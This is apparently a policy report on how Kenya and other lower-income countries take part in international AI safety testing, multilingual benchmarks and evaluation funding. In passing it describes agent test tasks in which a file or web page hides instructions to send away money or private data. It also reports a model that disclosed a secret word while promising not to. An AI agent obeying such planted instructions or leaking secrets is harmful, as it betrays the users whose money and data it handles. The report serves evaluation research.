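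A test can be fast and repeatable but still wrong. For example, some models seemed safe when tested in Yoruba because they barely understood it. Involving people who speak the language is part of making such a test rigorous.

It is harder to keep results comparable. If Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia each write their own scoring rules, nobody can tell from the results whether a model is safer in Nairobi than in Jakarta. Subramanian and colleagues report that speakers complained about experts developing safety benchmarks in isolation and applying them everywhere, but also wanted countries to harmonise their safety thresholds. A test could meet both demands if it had a common core that every country scored the same way and a local part that each country wrote for itself. Countries would still have to agree on the core, and a country with no say in it would control only the part of the test that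 other countries could ignore.

There is also little evidence on how often participation improves a test. Birhane and colleagues write that its benefits are hard to measure and to attribute, partly because some of them, such as trust and new skills, build up slowly. People who want wider participation because it finds more faults should therefore want a direct comparison in which two teams test the same chatbot, one with midwives involved from the start and one without, and independent doctors judge which faults matter. Others support participation because they think people should have a say in decisions that affect them. That argument doesn't depend on how many faults are found, but it does require that people have a real say.

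## What did Kenya do in the international joint tests?

Kenya is the Network's only low- or middle-income member, so its part in the three joint tests shows how much influence membership can give such a country. It has no recorded role in the pilot of November 2024. In early 2025, its staff checked models' answers in Swahili, and a few months later they also wrote ten of the test tasks. There is no published record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests.

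### From the pilot to testing agents

The pilot took place shortly before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. Adan and colleagues report that the American institute ran one of these in 14 languages, and that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot's report mentions input from other members without naming them, so Kenya may have helped, but there is no record of any African institution analysing the Swahili or Yoruba results.

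The February 2025 exercise combined a language test, led by Singapore and Japan, with a cybersecurity test led by the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test, which gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. An automated judge and human annotators each decided whether an answer was acceptable and whether the model had refused. Where they disagreed, the published results used the human verdict. Averaged across the languages, the annotators accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's.

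Singapore ran the test in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. It also wrote the annotators' guide and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the report's section on them. The Kenyan team found answers that switched to English partway through, answers that gave part of a harmful method before refusing, and, from one model, an answer that disclosed a secret word alongside a promise not to disclose it. In some harm categories, the two models' Swahili results differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

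Singapore and its partners took the prompts from three existing datasets, made by Meta, the AI consortium MLCommons and a Japanese research institute. None of the prompts came from Kenya. Some of the questions from the Japanese institute are about people in Japan. One Telugu prompt, for example, is about whether a man in Yokohama is somebody's biological parent. A question like that can show whether a model protects privacy, but it doesn't cover the particular ways people in Kenya or India lose their privacy.

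The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers. Singapore led a test of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led a test of hacking ability (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). In the fraud and leakage test, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, except that a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away money or private data. A third group was vague enough that a careless agent might, for instance, post a password in public. One model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent.

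Kenya did more in this exercise. It wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and the simulated tools they needed. It also translated the tasks into Swahili, annotated the results and helped analyse the records of the hacking test. Every member translated the same set of tasks, so Kenya's were also part of the test in languages such as French and Korean.

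Adan and colleagues say that Kenya and France were the only non-leading members to contribute new tasks. But France's tasks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and Seah and colleagues list only Kenya's as written for this exercise. Kenya's contribution may therefore be more distinctive than the coding suggests. However, Kenya contributed only ten tasks. Each counts for ten percentage points of a model's score, so they can't show reliably how well a model resists the kinds of fraud common in Kenya.

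### Who ran the models?

Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the last exercise. Seven of these are effectively blank because the pilot's report names only the three members that led it. The table covers the other 22, and each member's figure is out of the number of exercises in which its role is recorded. A member counts as having shaped the design if it led an exercise or contributed new tasks, measures or variations of the test.

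| Member | Led | Ran models | Shaped the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
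| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In this coding, every member that led an exercise also ran models in it, with one possible exception. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan as a leader of the last exercise, alongside Singapore and the United Kingdom, but there is no record of Japan running models in it. The exercise's own report does not name Japan as a leader.

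It is hard to explain Kenya's position by income alone, because Canada is a rich country and also ran no models. Canada's institute worked on Cantonese and Farsi in the language test and Farsi again in the agent test, and its staff helped analyse the hacking records. Canada contributed no new tasks, so by this count it had less influence over the design than Kenya.

Canada also had trouble with test material written elsewhere. Its annotators judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadian team strongly advised the Network to allow for regional and cultural differences in its next exercise. In that exercise, according to Seah and colleagues, members adapted some of the agent tasks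 to local culture, but not comprehensively.

The comparison with Canada is inconclusive, because Kenya was also unusual among the members that helped design the agent exercise without leading it. Of those four members (Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya), only Kenya did not run models. Adan and colleagues also report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. A shortage of computing power could have prevented Kenya from running the tests.

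Kenya may also have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues estimate that each of the two 2025 reports has four Kenyan authors, compared with 14 from Australia on the agent report. A team of four might reasonably have preferred to write tasks and check Swahili while Singapore handled the software. The documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role or had no alternative. They may also leave out work that participants did, since the leaders had more reason to describe their own part in detail.

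Kenya may have been freer to repeat the language test than the coding implies. Adan and colleagues find no documented right for it to do so. But both models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Vij and colleagues say the datasets and measures are publicly available through Moonshot. With suitable computers and Swahili-speaking annotators, Kenya could have run the test again without asking Singapore. The agent test would be harder to repeat, because its report doesn't name the models and one was closed, so outsiders couldn't download it.

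A country can influence a test without running models. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, but the hacking test used an American government version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Other testers could reuse Kenya's ten tasks in the same way. The clearest follow-up so far, however, is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes extended the work on leaks with 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Kenya was not a partner, and the study focused on leaks instead of fraud, the subject of Kenya's tasks.

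### How often were the automated judges wrong?

An automated judge saves money only if it usually agrees with people who know the language. In the February 2025 test, the judge and the annotators disagreed more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, but not in Swahili. The disagreement rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7).

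An overall error rate can hide serious mistakes. Japan's institute published its counts for 800 Japanese answers, of which its annotators found 111 unacceptable. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but it passed 59 of the 111, so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. Those 59 mistakes are only about 7 per cent of all 800 answers.

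The judge made mistakes in Swahili too. It failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi", which means "Sorry, I can't". Kenya's section of the language report gives examples like this one but no error rates.

Disagreement was much more common in the agent test, which used two judges. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The rates were highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili in most risk categories. Some of the detailed figures are above these ranges. Kenya's section gives 37.7 and 41.6 per cent for Swahili. In Hindi, one judge disagreed with people on 44 per cent of fraud tasks and 52 per cent of leakage tasks, so its overall rate must have been above 41 per cent.

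The increase could have causes other than worse judges. An agent's work is harder to mark than a single answer, because the judge has to follow every step and decide whether a half-finished crime counts as a failure. The organisers also changed the method. Japan's team had pointed out that in the language test, annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have led some of them to agree with it. In the agent test, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts off the main annotation sheet, which probably made people freer to disagree.

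Annotators can differ from each other as well. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained hidden instructions. In Swahili, the Kenyan annotators marked one model as passing all 13 and the other as passing none. In English, the two models passed four and two of the same tasks. The models may have behaved that differently in Swahili, but the annotators may also have interpreted the rules differently. If they did, some of the judges' apparent errors in Swahili come from inconsistent human marking.

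Adan and colleagues link the judges' errors to the division of work, writing that the instruments performed worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over infrastructure. They add that the records can't show that one caused the other. The link looks weak. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and India isn't a member of the Network. Canada worked on Farsi and ran no models in the agent test, but Farsi was not among the three worst languages. In the earlier test, disagreement was highest in Japanese, although Japan had helped to lead that test and ran models itself.

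The choice of judge may be a better explanation. One of the two judges in the agent test officially supports only English, and models are generally weaker in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili than in French or Japanese because they were trained on less text in those languages. An institute in Nairobi with its own computers would have had the same difficulty if it had used the same judge.

Control over the automated judges still matters for fixing the problem. Kenya's section recommends adjusting the judges for Swahili and paying for more fluent annotators, but there is no record that Kenya could change or replace the judges. France wrote its own instructions for a judge and tried them on a model it ran itself. Kenyan staff did have some power over the results. They decided whether each agent passed in Swahili, although they had to follow Singapore's guide, and the published pass rates depended on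 these human verdicts.

### Was Kenya's participation real?

The eight criteria from the previous section can be applied to Kenya's part in the agent exercise, where it did the most.

| Criterion | What the public record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Kenya wrote tasks before the tests ran, but the report doesn't say whether it helped to choose the harms | Partly met |
| Agenda power | Its ten tasks became part of the test, but it had no recorded right to add or block a harm | Partly met |
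| Pay | Nothing on who paid for the Kenyan team's time | Unknown |
| Access | Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tasks and sent out the results; there is no record of Kenya having its own access to the models | Not met |
| Scoring | Kenyan staff decided the Swahili verdicts and checked the judges, using Singapore's guide | Partly met |
| Right to publish | Kenyan staff are named as authors and have their own section, but no terms for separate publication are public | Unknown |
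| Duty to respond | No list of members' proposals with replies | Not met |
| Continuity | Kenya took part in both 2025 exercises, but no terms for future access or funding are public | Unknown |

Kenya's role was more than token consultation, because the test would have been different without it. But Kenya did not have a secure share in the decisions. Singapore accepted the ten tasks, but nothing on record would have stopped it from refusing them. Adan and colleagues use a stricter definition of agenda power and reach a similar conclusion. They say Kenya partly met that definition by contributing tasks, although it did not lead a strand or set the scoring.

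Members' suggestions sometimes changed the method. Japan's section of the language report recommended hiding the judge's verdicts from annotators, and members largely did so in the next exercise. Kenya's advice on Swahili judges has had no traceable effect, partly because the Network has not published another joint exercise in which members could have acted on it.

### What is in the 2026 best-practice document?

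The Network's later guidance could have built on what Kenya found. A list of points its members agreed on, published in February 2026, included languages. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. It adds that this "may require" tests in several languages, which leaves testers to decide whether to run them.

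The best-practice document followed in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of it covers four topics, and neither language nor local context is among them, so both seem less prominent than they were in February. An evaluator in Nairobi could still use the document's advice on objectives to choose a test that suits Kenyan conditions.

The omission matters because the guidance is about automated evaluation. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) defines this as scoring each answer without direct human judgement, often with another language model. In the agent test, that method was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The UK summary mentions scoring criteria but not the need to check an automated judge separately in each language. Anyone using the guidance for a Swahili chatbot would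 be wise to have Swahili speakers mark a sample of the answers first.

Kenya's part in writing the guidance is unclear. The document, published as NAAIMES (2026) after the Network's initials, lists Kenya among the ten members and says that the guidance was developed from members' work. Neither the document nor the UK summary identifies a particular contribution by Kenya.

Other members' contributions are easier to find. Australia says it contributed through its AI safety institute. The UK summary says the guidance builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST, the American standards agency. The United States had already claimed influence over the February list. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the agreed points reflect many of its AI centre's efforts and that the centre will continue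 to advocate for American interests in the Network.

Kenya is also missing from the series of papers that members published alongside the guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists the EU AI Office, France and Singapore as the other contributors. Kenya may have commented on drafts or helped in meetings that nobody wrote up. Kenya had not run models in the joint tests, but that alone can't explain its absence from the list, because Canada had not run any either.

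## How do AI developers involve people in lower-income countries?

AI developers offer researchers in poorer countries free access to models, build benchmarks with local experts, and pay people to write and mark test questions. In the best-documented projects, these people often influenced what a test covered, but the published accounts don't mention any case of them delaying or changing a model's release.

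### Free access to models

Closed models such as GPT-4o run on the developer's computers, and outside testers normally pay for every question they send. Several companies offer researchers free computing power or credits, which work like a prepaid balance. Adan and colleagues collected the published terms of seven companies' programmes as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | What researchers get | How long it lasts | How to continue |
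|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model access | One project; length not disclosed | Apply again, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic | Model access | One project | Apply again |
| Google | Cloud credits; an academic programme for its Gemma models | One credit cycle | Compete again |
| Microsoft | Cloud credits | Length of the credit agreement | Apply again |
| Amazon | Cloud credits | 12 months | Compete again |
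| Oracle | Cloud credits | One project | Apply again |
| Cohere | Research grant | One grant cycle | Compete again |

None of these programmes renews automatically, so a team that wants to test each new version of a model has to keep applying, and the company can turn it down. The companies also don't disclose what researchers may publish. Their private contracts could let researchers publish anything, but an applicant can't check that in advance.

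OpenAI and Anthropic apply their usage policies to researchers too. Those policies ban many harmful requests, but safety testers have to make such requests to see whether the model refuses them. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work warning that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Under these programmes, the company chooses the researchers, who then choose their own questions. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call such schemes useful but object that they let companies select their own evaluators. The paper calls for companies to protect good-faith research on AI models, as software firms protect people who look for security flaws.

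A dollar of credit also buys less testing in some languages. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and most models split Amharic or Yoruba into more tokens than English text with the same meaning. According to research that Adan and colleagues cite, speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same useful output. Companies set their prices in US dollars, so the local cost rises whenever the local currency falls against the dollar.

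### OpenAI's part in Uhura

A developer can be closely involved in a test of its own models, as OpenAI was with Uhura, the African-language benchmark that ran on its credits. Adan and colleagues classify the benchmark's design as African-led, but Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Uhura* that OpenAI also paid for the development of the datasets. Three of the paper's 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper thanks other OpenAI staff for discussions that "helped shape our research direction".

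Five authors belonged to Masakhane, and all five also listed universities or institutes in Germany, the United States, Britain or Canada. Two others were at South African universities. "Shared" would describe the design better than "African-led", although the affiliations outside Africa don't make the project less African, since many African researchers work abroad.

Bayes and colleagues translated TruthfulQA and a set of school science questions for children aged about 8 to 13 from English into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They acknowledge the Western bias of both tests but don't record who proposed translating them instead of writing new ones, so OpenAI's influence on that choice is unknown.

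On TruthfulQA, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 82.5 per cent in English and an average of 69.3 per cent in the six African languages. GPT-4o's score fell further, from 80.4 to 58.1 per cent. OpenAI's funding evidently didn't stop the team from publishing these unflattering gaps. But o1-preview also beat every other model tested in the African languages, so the project can't show how OpenAI would have reacted if a rival had come first.

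Even with credits, the team found o1-preview too expensive to include when it tested whether a few worked examples improved models' science answers.

Masakhane recruited the translators, and the project paid them more than the local living wage. They could skip or flag a question that made no sense in their language, and a coordinator for each language checked the work. The team then published the questions and its translation software, so any institute that can pay for access to the models can repeat the test. But developers can also train their models on published questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes a high score less meaningful.

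### Benchmarks built with local people

Other projects started from local knowledge instead of an English test. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark written by Indian experts on Indian culture and everyday life. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot run by Google Research and Uganda's Makerere University, in which professionals from five African countries wrote questions likely to draw harmful answers from a model.

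The third project, Samiksha, is the work of Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project in New York and Karya, an Indian organisation that gives people on low incomes paid data work. It grew out of Pariksha, an earlier comparison of 29 models in ten Indian languages that used 90,000 human assessments, according to Microsoft. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports on Samiksha's pilot, which covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. A second paper, *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), describes the full version, which adds law, education and finance.

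| Project | Local people involved | Questions | Languages | Who set the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndQA | 261 experts | 2,278 | 12, including English and Hinglish | Apparently OpenAI, which looked for experts in ten fields |
| Amplify | 155 experts | 8,091 | 7, including English | Google and African researchers, using lists from the World Health Organization and similar bodies |
| Samiksha pilot | 5 civil-society groups and 15 question writers | 810 new, 780 adapted | 3 | The civil-society groups, in interviews |
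| Full Samiksha | 14 civil-society groups and paid data workers | More than 23,000 | 11, including English | The civil-society groups |

The IndQA experts had considerable power over the scoring. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria with points attached, and an automated judge checks answers against that list. But OpenAI decided which questions to keep. It tested each one on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably.

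This filter keeps the test hard enough to show progress, but it could also remove an expert's most important question because GPT-4o answered it well. The remaining questions show where the models were weak, which may differ from what the experts thought mattered most. OpenAI warns that the filter could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

OpenAI's IndQA benchmark covers fields such as food, sport, architecture, religion and law. It can measure how well a model answers questions about India, but it is less useful for finding out whether the model harms people there. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to begin with India, which it calls ChatGPT's second-largest market. The company wants to build similar benchmarks for other regions.

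Samiksha gave civil-society groups more influence over what was tested. Four of the five groups in the pilot had already launched chatbots, and two shared questions that users had sent. One example question in the resulting list comes from a person who can't speak freely to a gynaecologist because the doctor tells the patient's mother everything. A test limited to dangerous medical advice would probably not cover that problem.

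The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* presents this approach as a reversal of the usual one. That description is fair for the choice of topics but less so for the rest of the design. The researchers turned their interview notes into themes and selected the three models for the pilot. They also condensed the groups' advice on scoring into four criteria that almost any chatbot test could use: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

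The pilot's scoring had a more serious weakness. The researchers chose not to write reference answers, partly because doctors' time was expensive and partly because they feared reintroducing institutional bias. So ordinary speakers of each language judged whether medical advice seemed accurate. One question asks whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever, and a person who believes it does might give a model a higher score for agreeing. The full version of Samiksha added expert reviews.

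In the Amplify pilot, local professionals wrote the questions but had to fit them into categories the project team had set. For example, the app offered health workers only health topics. The team later found that its list had missed much of how traditional practices and beliefs affect whether people seek treatment. More than 60 per cent of the 8,091 questions were in English, so the pilot did less for African languages than the total suggests. A question in any language can still be local, though, such as one that refers to a belief, attributed to men in Uganda, that having sex standing up prevents HIV infection.

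The Amplify dataset credits its 155 contributors as "data authors", which is more recognition than most annotators get. The credit doesn't give them control over how their questions are used later, and the team suggests using the questions to train other software as well as to test models. The paper analyses the questions but doesn't report how any model answered them, so readers can't tell whether Google's models failed or whether Google changed anything.

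### Who gets paid, and for what?

The civil-society groups in the Samiksha pilot worked without pay. Hamna and colleagues found them willing to help but short of time, so the researchers asked for only a few sessions of about an hour. This made it easier for small groups to take part, but it left the researchers with the long work of interpreting what the groups said.

Karya paid the data workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each evaluation task. A worker who wrote 50 questions and adapted another 50 would have earned 1,000 rupees, or about $12. If each question took five minutes, that would be 120 rupees an hour. Bhat and colleagues say that Karya pays substantially more than India's minimum wage.

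These workers had more freedom than many annotators. Hamna and colleagues explain that a company such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk usually recruits people, sets the terms and decides which submissions are acceptable, with little room for feedback. In one of the pilot's tasks, workers saw two answers to the same question, picked the one they preferred without being told what a good answer looked like, and recorded a spoken explanation.

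The workers preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, overall, but GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, ranked the Indian model Sarvam-M first, so replacing the workers with GPT-4o would have changed the winner. The judge's scores for individual answers also had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, where 0 means no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 means they do so perfectly. Some of the difference may come from inconsistent marking by the workers, whose scores varied much more than the judge's.

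The 15 people who wrote the pilot's questions weren't typical of rural or low-income India. They were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education. The project relied on the civil-society groups to speak for poorer communities. The groups knew those communities well, but none of their members judged which answer was better in a test unless they also worked for Karya.

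Amplify offered participants money or recognition, such as certificates, and adapted the rewards to each country. Experienced professionals were too busy to recruit in large numbers, so the team recruited younger ones with at least three years of work experience, and the quality of the questions dropped slightly. The team acknowledges that recruiting more experienced people may affect its costs.

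Money doesn't solve every problem with this kind of work. The Amplify experts were doing part of a red-teamer's job, and in Uganda, where the law punishes same-sex relations, some of them feared repercussions if they wrote hostile questions about sexual orientation. A local test can therefore miss a serious harm because the people best placed to describe it are afraid to. An organisation outside the country might have to write those questions, ideally with Ugandans contributing anonymously.

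### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit, companies promised to do more of this testing. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. He described them as voluntary, according to *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*, a news-agency report published by ThePrint.

The companies promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their AI systems, and to strengthen their testing to make AI more inclusive, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the second promise's title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

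*The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, has the longest list of signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI pact. It names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* gives the same list without Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, although Chinese models are popular in many poorer countries and people in the Samiksha pilot rated Qwen3, a Chinese model, highest.

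Participants can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes sense for companies with very different products, but it would also let a company translate an English benchmark into 20 languages, score the answers with an automated judge and claim to have met its commitment.

Bhatia and colleagues call the promise on languages a massive step forward, but they worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want local experts to help design the tests and then run some themselves. Where companies do the testing, Bhatia and colleagues want the detailed results published, followed by reports to the communities involved on what has improved. The promise, as press reports describe it, includes none of these measures.

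Companies also have few good tests to choose from. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many existing tests also aren't specific to a particular use, such as health advice.

The commitments still suggest that a middle-income host can influence what developers say they will test. Bhatia and colleagues credit years of work by language researchers, academics and campaigners, but they are campaigners and researchers themselves, so they have an interest in that explanation. The Indian government's role as host may have mattered more. Either way, the companies made a specific promise about testing, which goes further than a summit declaration's general call for inclusion.

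### Access before release

A promise to test in more languages protects people best if the tests happen before a model goes on sale. Most of the projects described here came too late for that. Uhura tested models that were already on sale. The Samiksha pilot used Llama 3.1, which had been out for about a year. OpenAI checked IndQA's questions against GPT-5 only after launching it, so the finished benchmark can't have affected the launch.

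IndQA could influence later models, because OpenAI plans to report how they do on it. But the announcement doesn't set a minimum score for release. Bhat and colleagues write that a few people or organisations in the West typically make release decisions, and that standard testing rarely includes benchmarks from the Global South.

Developers have understandable reasons to let few outsiders test an unreleased model. A tester might tell a competitor what the model can do, or publish a way around its safeguards before the company has fixed the problem. Staff have to set up testers' accounts and answer their questions in the busy weeks before a launch. A company that admits one group from Nairobi may also have to explain why it refused another from Dhaka.

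The security argument is strongest when testers need to examine a model's internal workings. It is weaker for a health test in Swahili, because testers can send questions over the internet without having a copy of the model. They can find dangerous advice this way, but often cannot tell why the model gives it. Confidentiality is a stronger concern for such a test, but a contract could require testers to say nothing until the model launches and guarantee their right to publish afterwards. Without that guarantee, the company would get free advice and the public might never learn what the testers found.

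Cost is a poor reason to refuse a small test. The Samiksha pilot had 270 new questions in each language. At 20 rupees per evaluation task, having one person check a new model's answers in one language would cost 5,400 rupees, or a little over $60. Training, coordination and a doctor's review would add to the cost, but the total would still be very small by a large developer's standards. If the questions already existed, five people marking 54 answers each could finish in a day or so.

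Early access alone would not give the testers a say over the release, because the company could receive their report and still launch the model on schedule. To give them a say, the company would have to state beforehand which results would delay the launch, such as the model missing more than a certain share of emergencies in Swahili, and let the testers publish the figure they measure.

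## What do funders pay for, and on what terms?

Marking the answers to a small health test can cost about $60, but the people who design the test, negotiate with clinics and publish the results need salaries. Foundations, aid agencies and development banks from richer countries pay for much of this work in low- and middle-income countries. Several of their programmes examine tools that are already in use or nearly ready, so these programmes are more relevant to deployment risk than to frontier testing.

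### Who can apply, and for what?

The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have put $60 million over three years into Evidence for AI in Health, or EVAH, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026), its first call, invited studies of AI tools that help frontline health workers with decisions such as a diagnosis or a referral.

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry run a broader programme, AI for Development (AI4D). They announced the £38 million partnership at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, according to AI4D. The present phase runs until 2029. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes two additions from late 2025: a safety hub in Cape Town, and an alliance with Google.org and the charity Community Jameel to study which AI tools work.

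| Programme | Money and length | Who leads | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAH, tools in early use | Up to $1 million for 3 to 12 months | An organisation based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia | How a tool fits into clinics' work |
| EVAH, tools ready to spread | Up to $3 million for 12 to 24 months | The same | Effects on patients and health services |
| AI4D research call | Up to four grants of up to CAD1 million, for up to 36 months | An organisation based in a low- or middle-income African country | Social and economic effects, such as lost jobs |
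| AI Evidence Alliance | More than CAD5 million in total | Not stated at launch | Which AI tools work, and for whom |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Not stated at launch | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance | African priorities in AI safety debates |

EVAH's rules give local institutions substantial control over the money. The lead organisation receives the grant and is accountable for it, and at least 80 per cent of the funds must go to organisations in the three regions. Applicants also choose their own research method. But the foundations chose the subject, and each decides for itself which projects to fund.

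EVAH won't consider tools that patients use directly, or chatbots that are separate from health workers' normal systems. This excludes the invented example from earlier, a Swahili chatbot for pregnant women. The foundations may have good reasons to start with health workers, whom a ministry can train and supervise. But a woman using a chatbot alone has no nurse with her who might notice a dangerous answer.

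The rules also favour groups with good connections. Applicants had 40 days to prepare a proposal. EVAH's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* required a letter of support from a clinic, ministry or similar partner unless the applicant ran the clinical work itself. Companies could apply, and the eligibility rules did not require evaluators to be independent of the tool's maker.

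Other grants pay for language resources that future tests may need. LINGUA Africa selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). These projects are tied to uses in health, farming and justice, so any benefit to safety testing will probably be indirect.

### Does capacity follow the money?

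Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that poorer countries have few evaluators because hardly anyone pays for evaluations. They think people acquire the skills once there is paid work, and that there will be steady paid work only when somebody with power over an AI system requires an evaluation. Most regulators don't require evaluations, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require them.

By one estimate, about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development. None of them is known to make independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers, which changed how a generation of dams and roads was planned, don't mention AI, according to the same source.

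EVAH doesn't contradict this claim, because it funds evaluations but doesn't require anyone to accept one. A team that expects its tool to do well has more reason to apply than a team with something to hide. EVAH also covers only health, and its $20 million a year is 3 to 6 per cent of the annual total that Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate.

They support their argument with examples from other fields. American securities law in the 1930s created much of the modern financial audit industry. In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations on the main American website tripled within two years.

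The medical example is weaker than it looks because the researchers already knew how to run trials and only had to fill in a form, whereas an audit of a welfare system needs statisticians, lawyers and people who know how the welfare office works. Conditions also have little effect if nobody enforces them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard mention that New York City has required bias audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered published one.

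The main alternative view is that evaluators lack more than money. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy paper by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. It describes shortages of skills and computing power, expensive training, and specialists who leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Some governments also have more urgent concerns, such as hunger or ethnic violence.

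Data protection law is another obstacle. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use two complicated and costly techniques to test AI safety without breaking local rules on personal data. According to Dias, removing people's identities could have protected them equally well for a fraction of the price, but the law did not allow that option. A bigger grant would have covered the expense but not changed the law.

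Yet one of Dias's interviewees supports the funding argument, saying that the companies in the Global South that have their AI checked are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI law. Demand seems to produce evaluations even where skills are scarce.

Funders can sometimes also help auditors get access. Amnesty International could not get access to the Indian welfare system it wanted to audit, but Eticas got broad access to the data behind the Latin American child-welfare score after the institution that had financed the system asked for an audit. A lender can make access a condition of its loan, which a campaign group can't do.

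Funding can also build capacity in the wrong country. A British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance (audits and other checks on AI) in the UK in 2024. If every development bank began to require audits next year, those firms could bid immediately, while a new group in Kampala would still be hiring staff. The demand would create jobs in the UK unless the funders also adopted something like EVAH's rule on local leadership.

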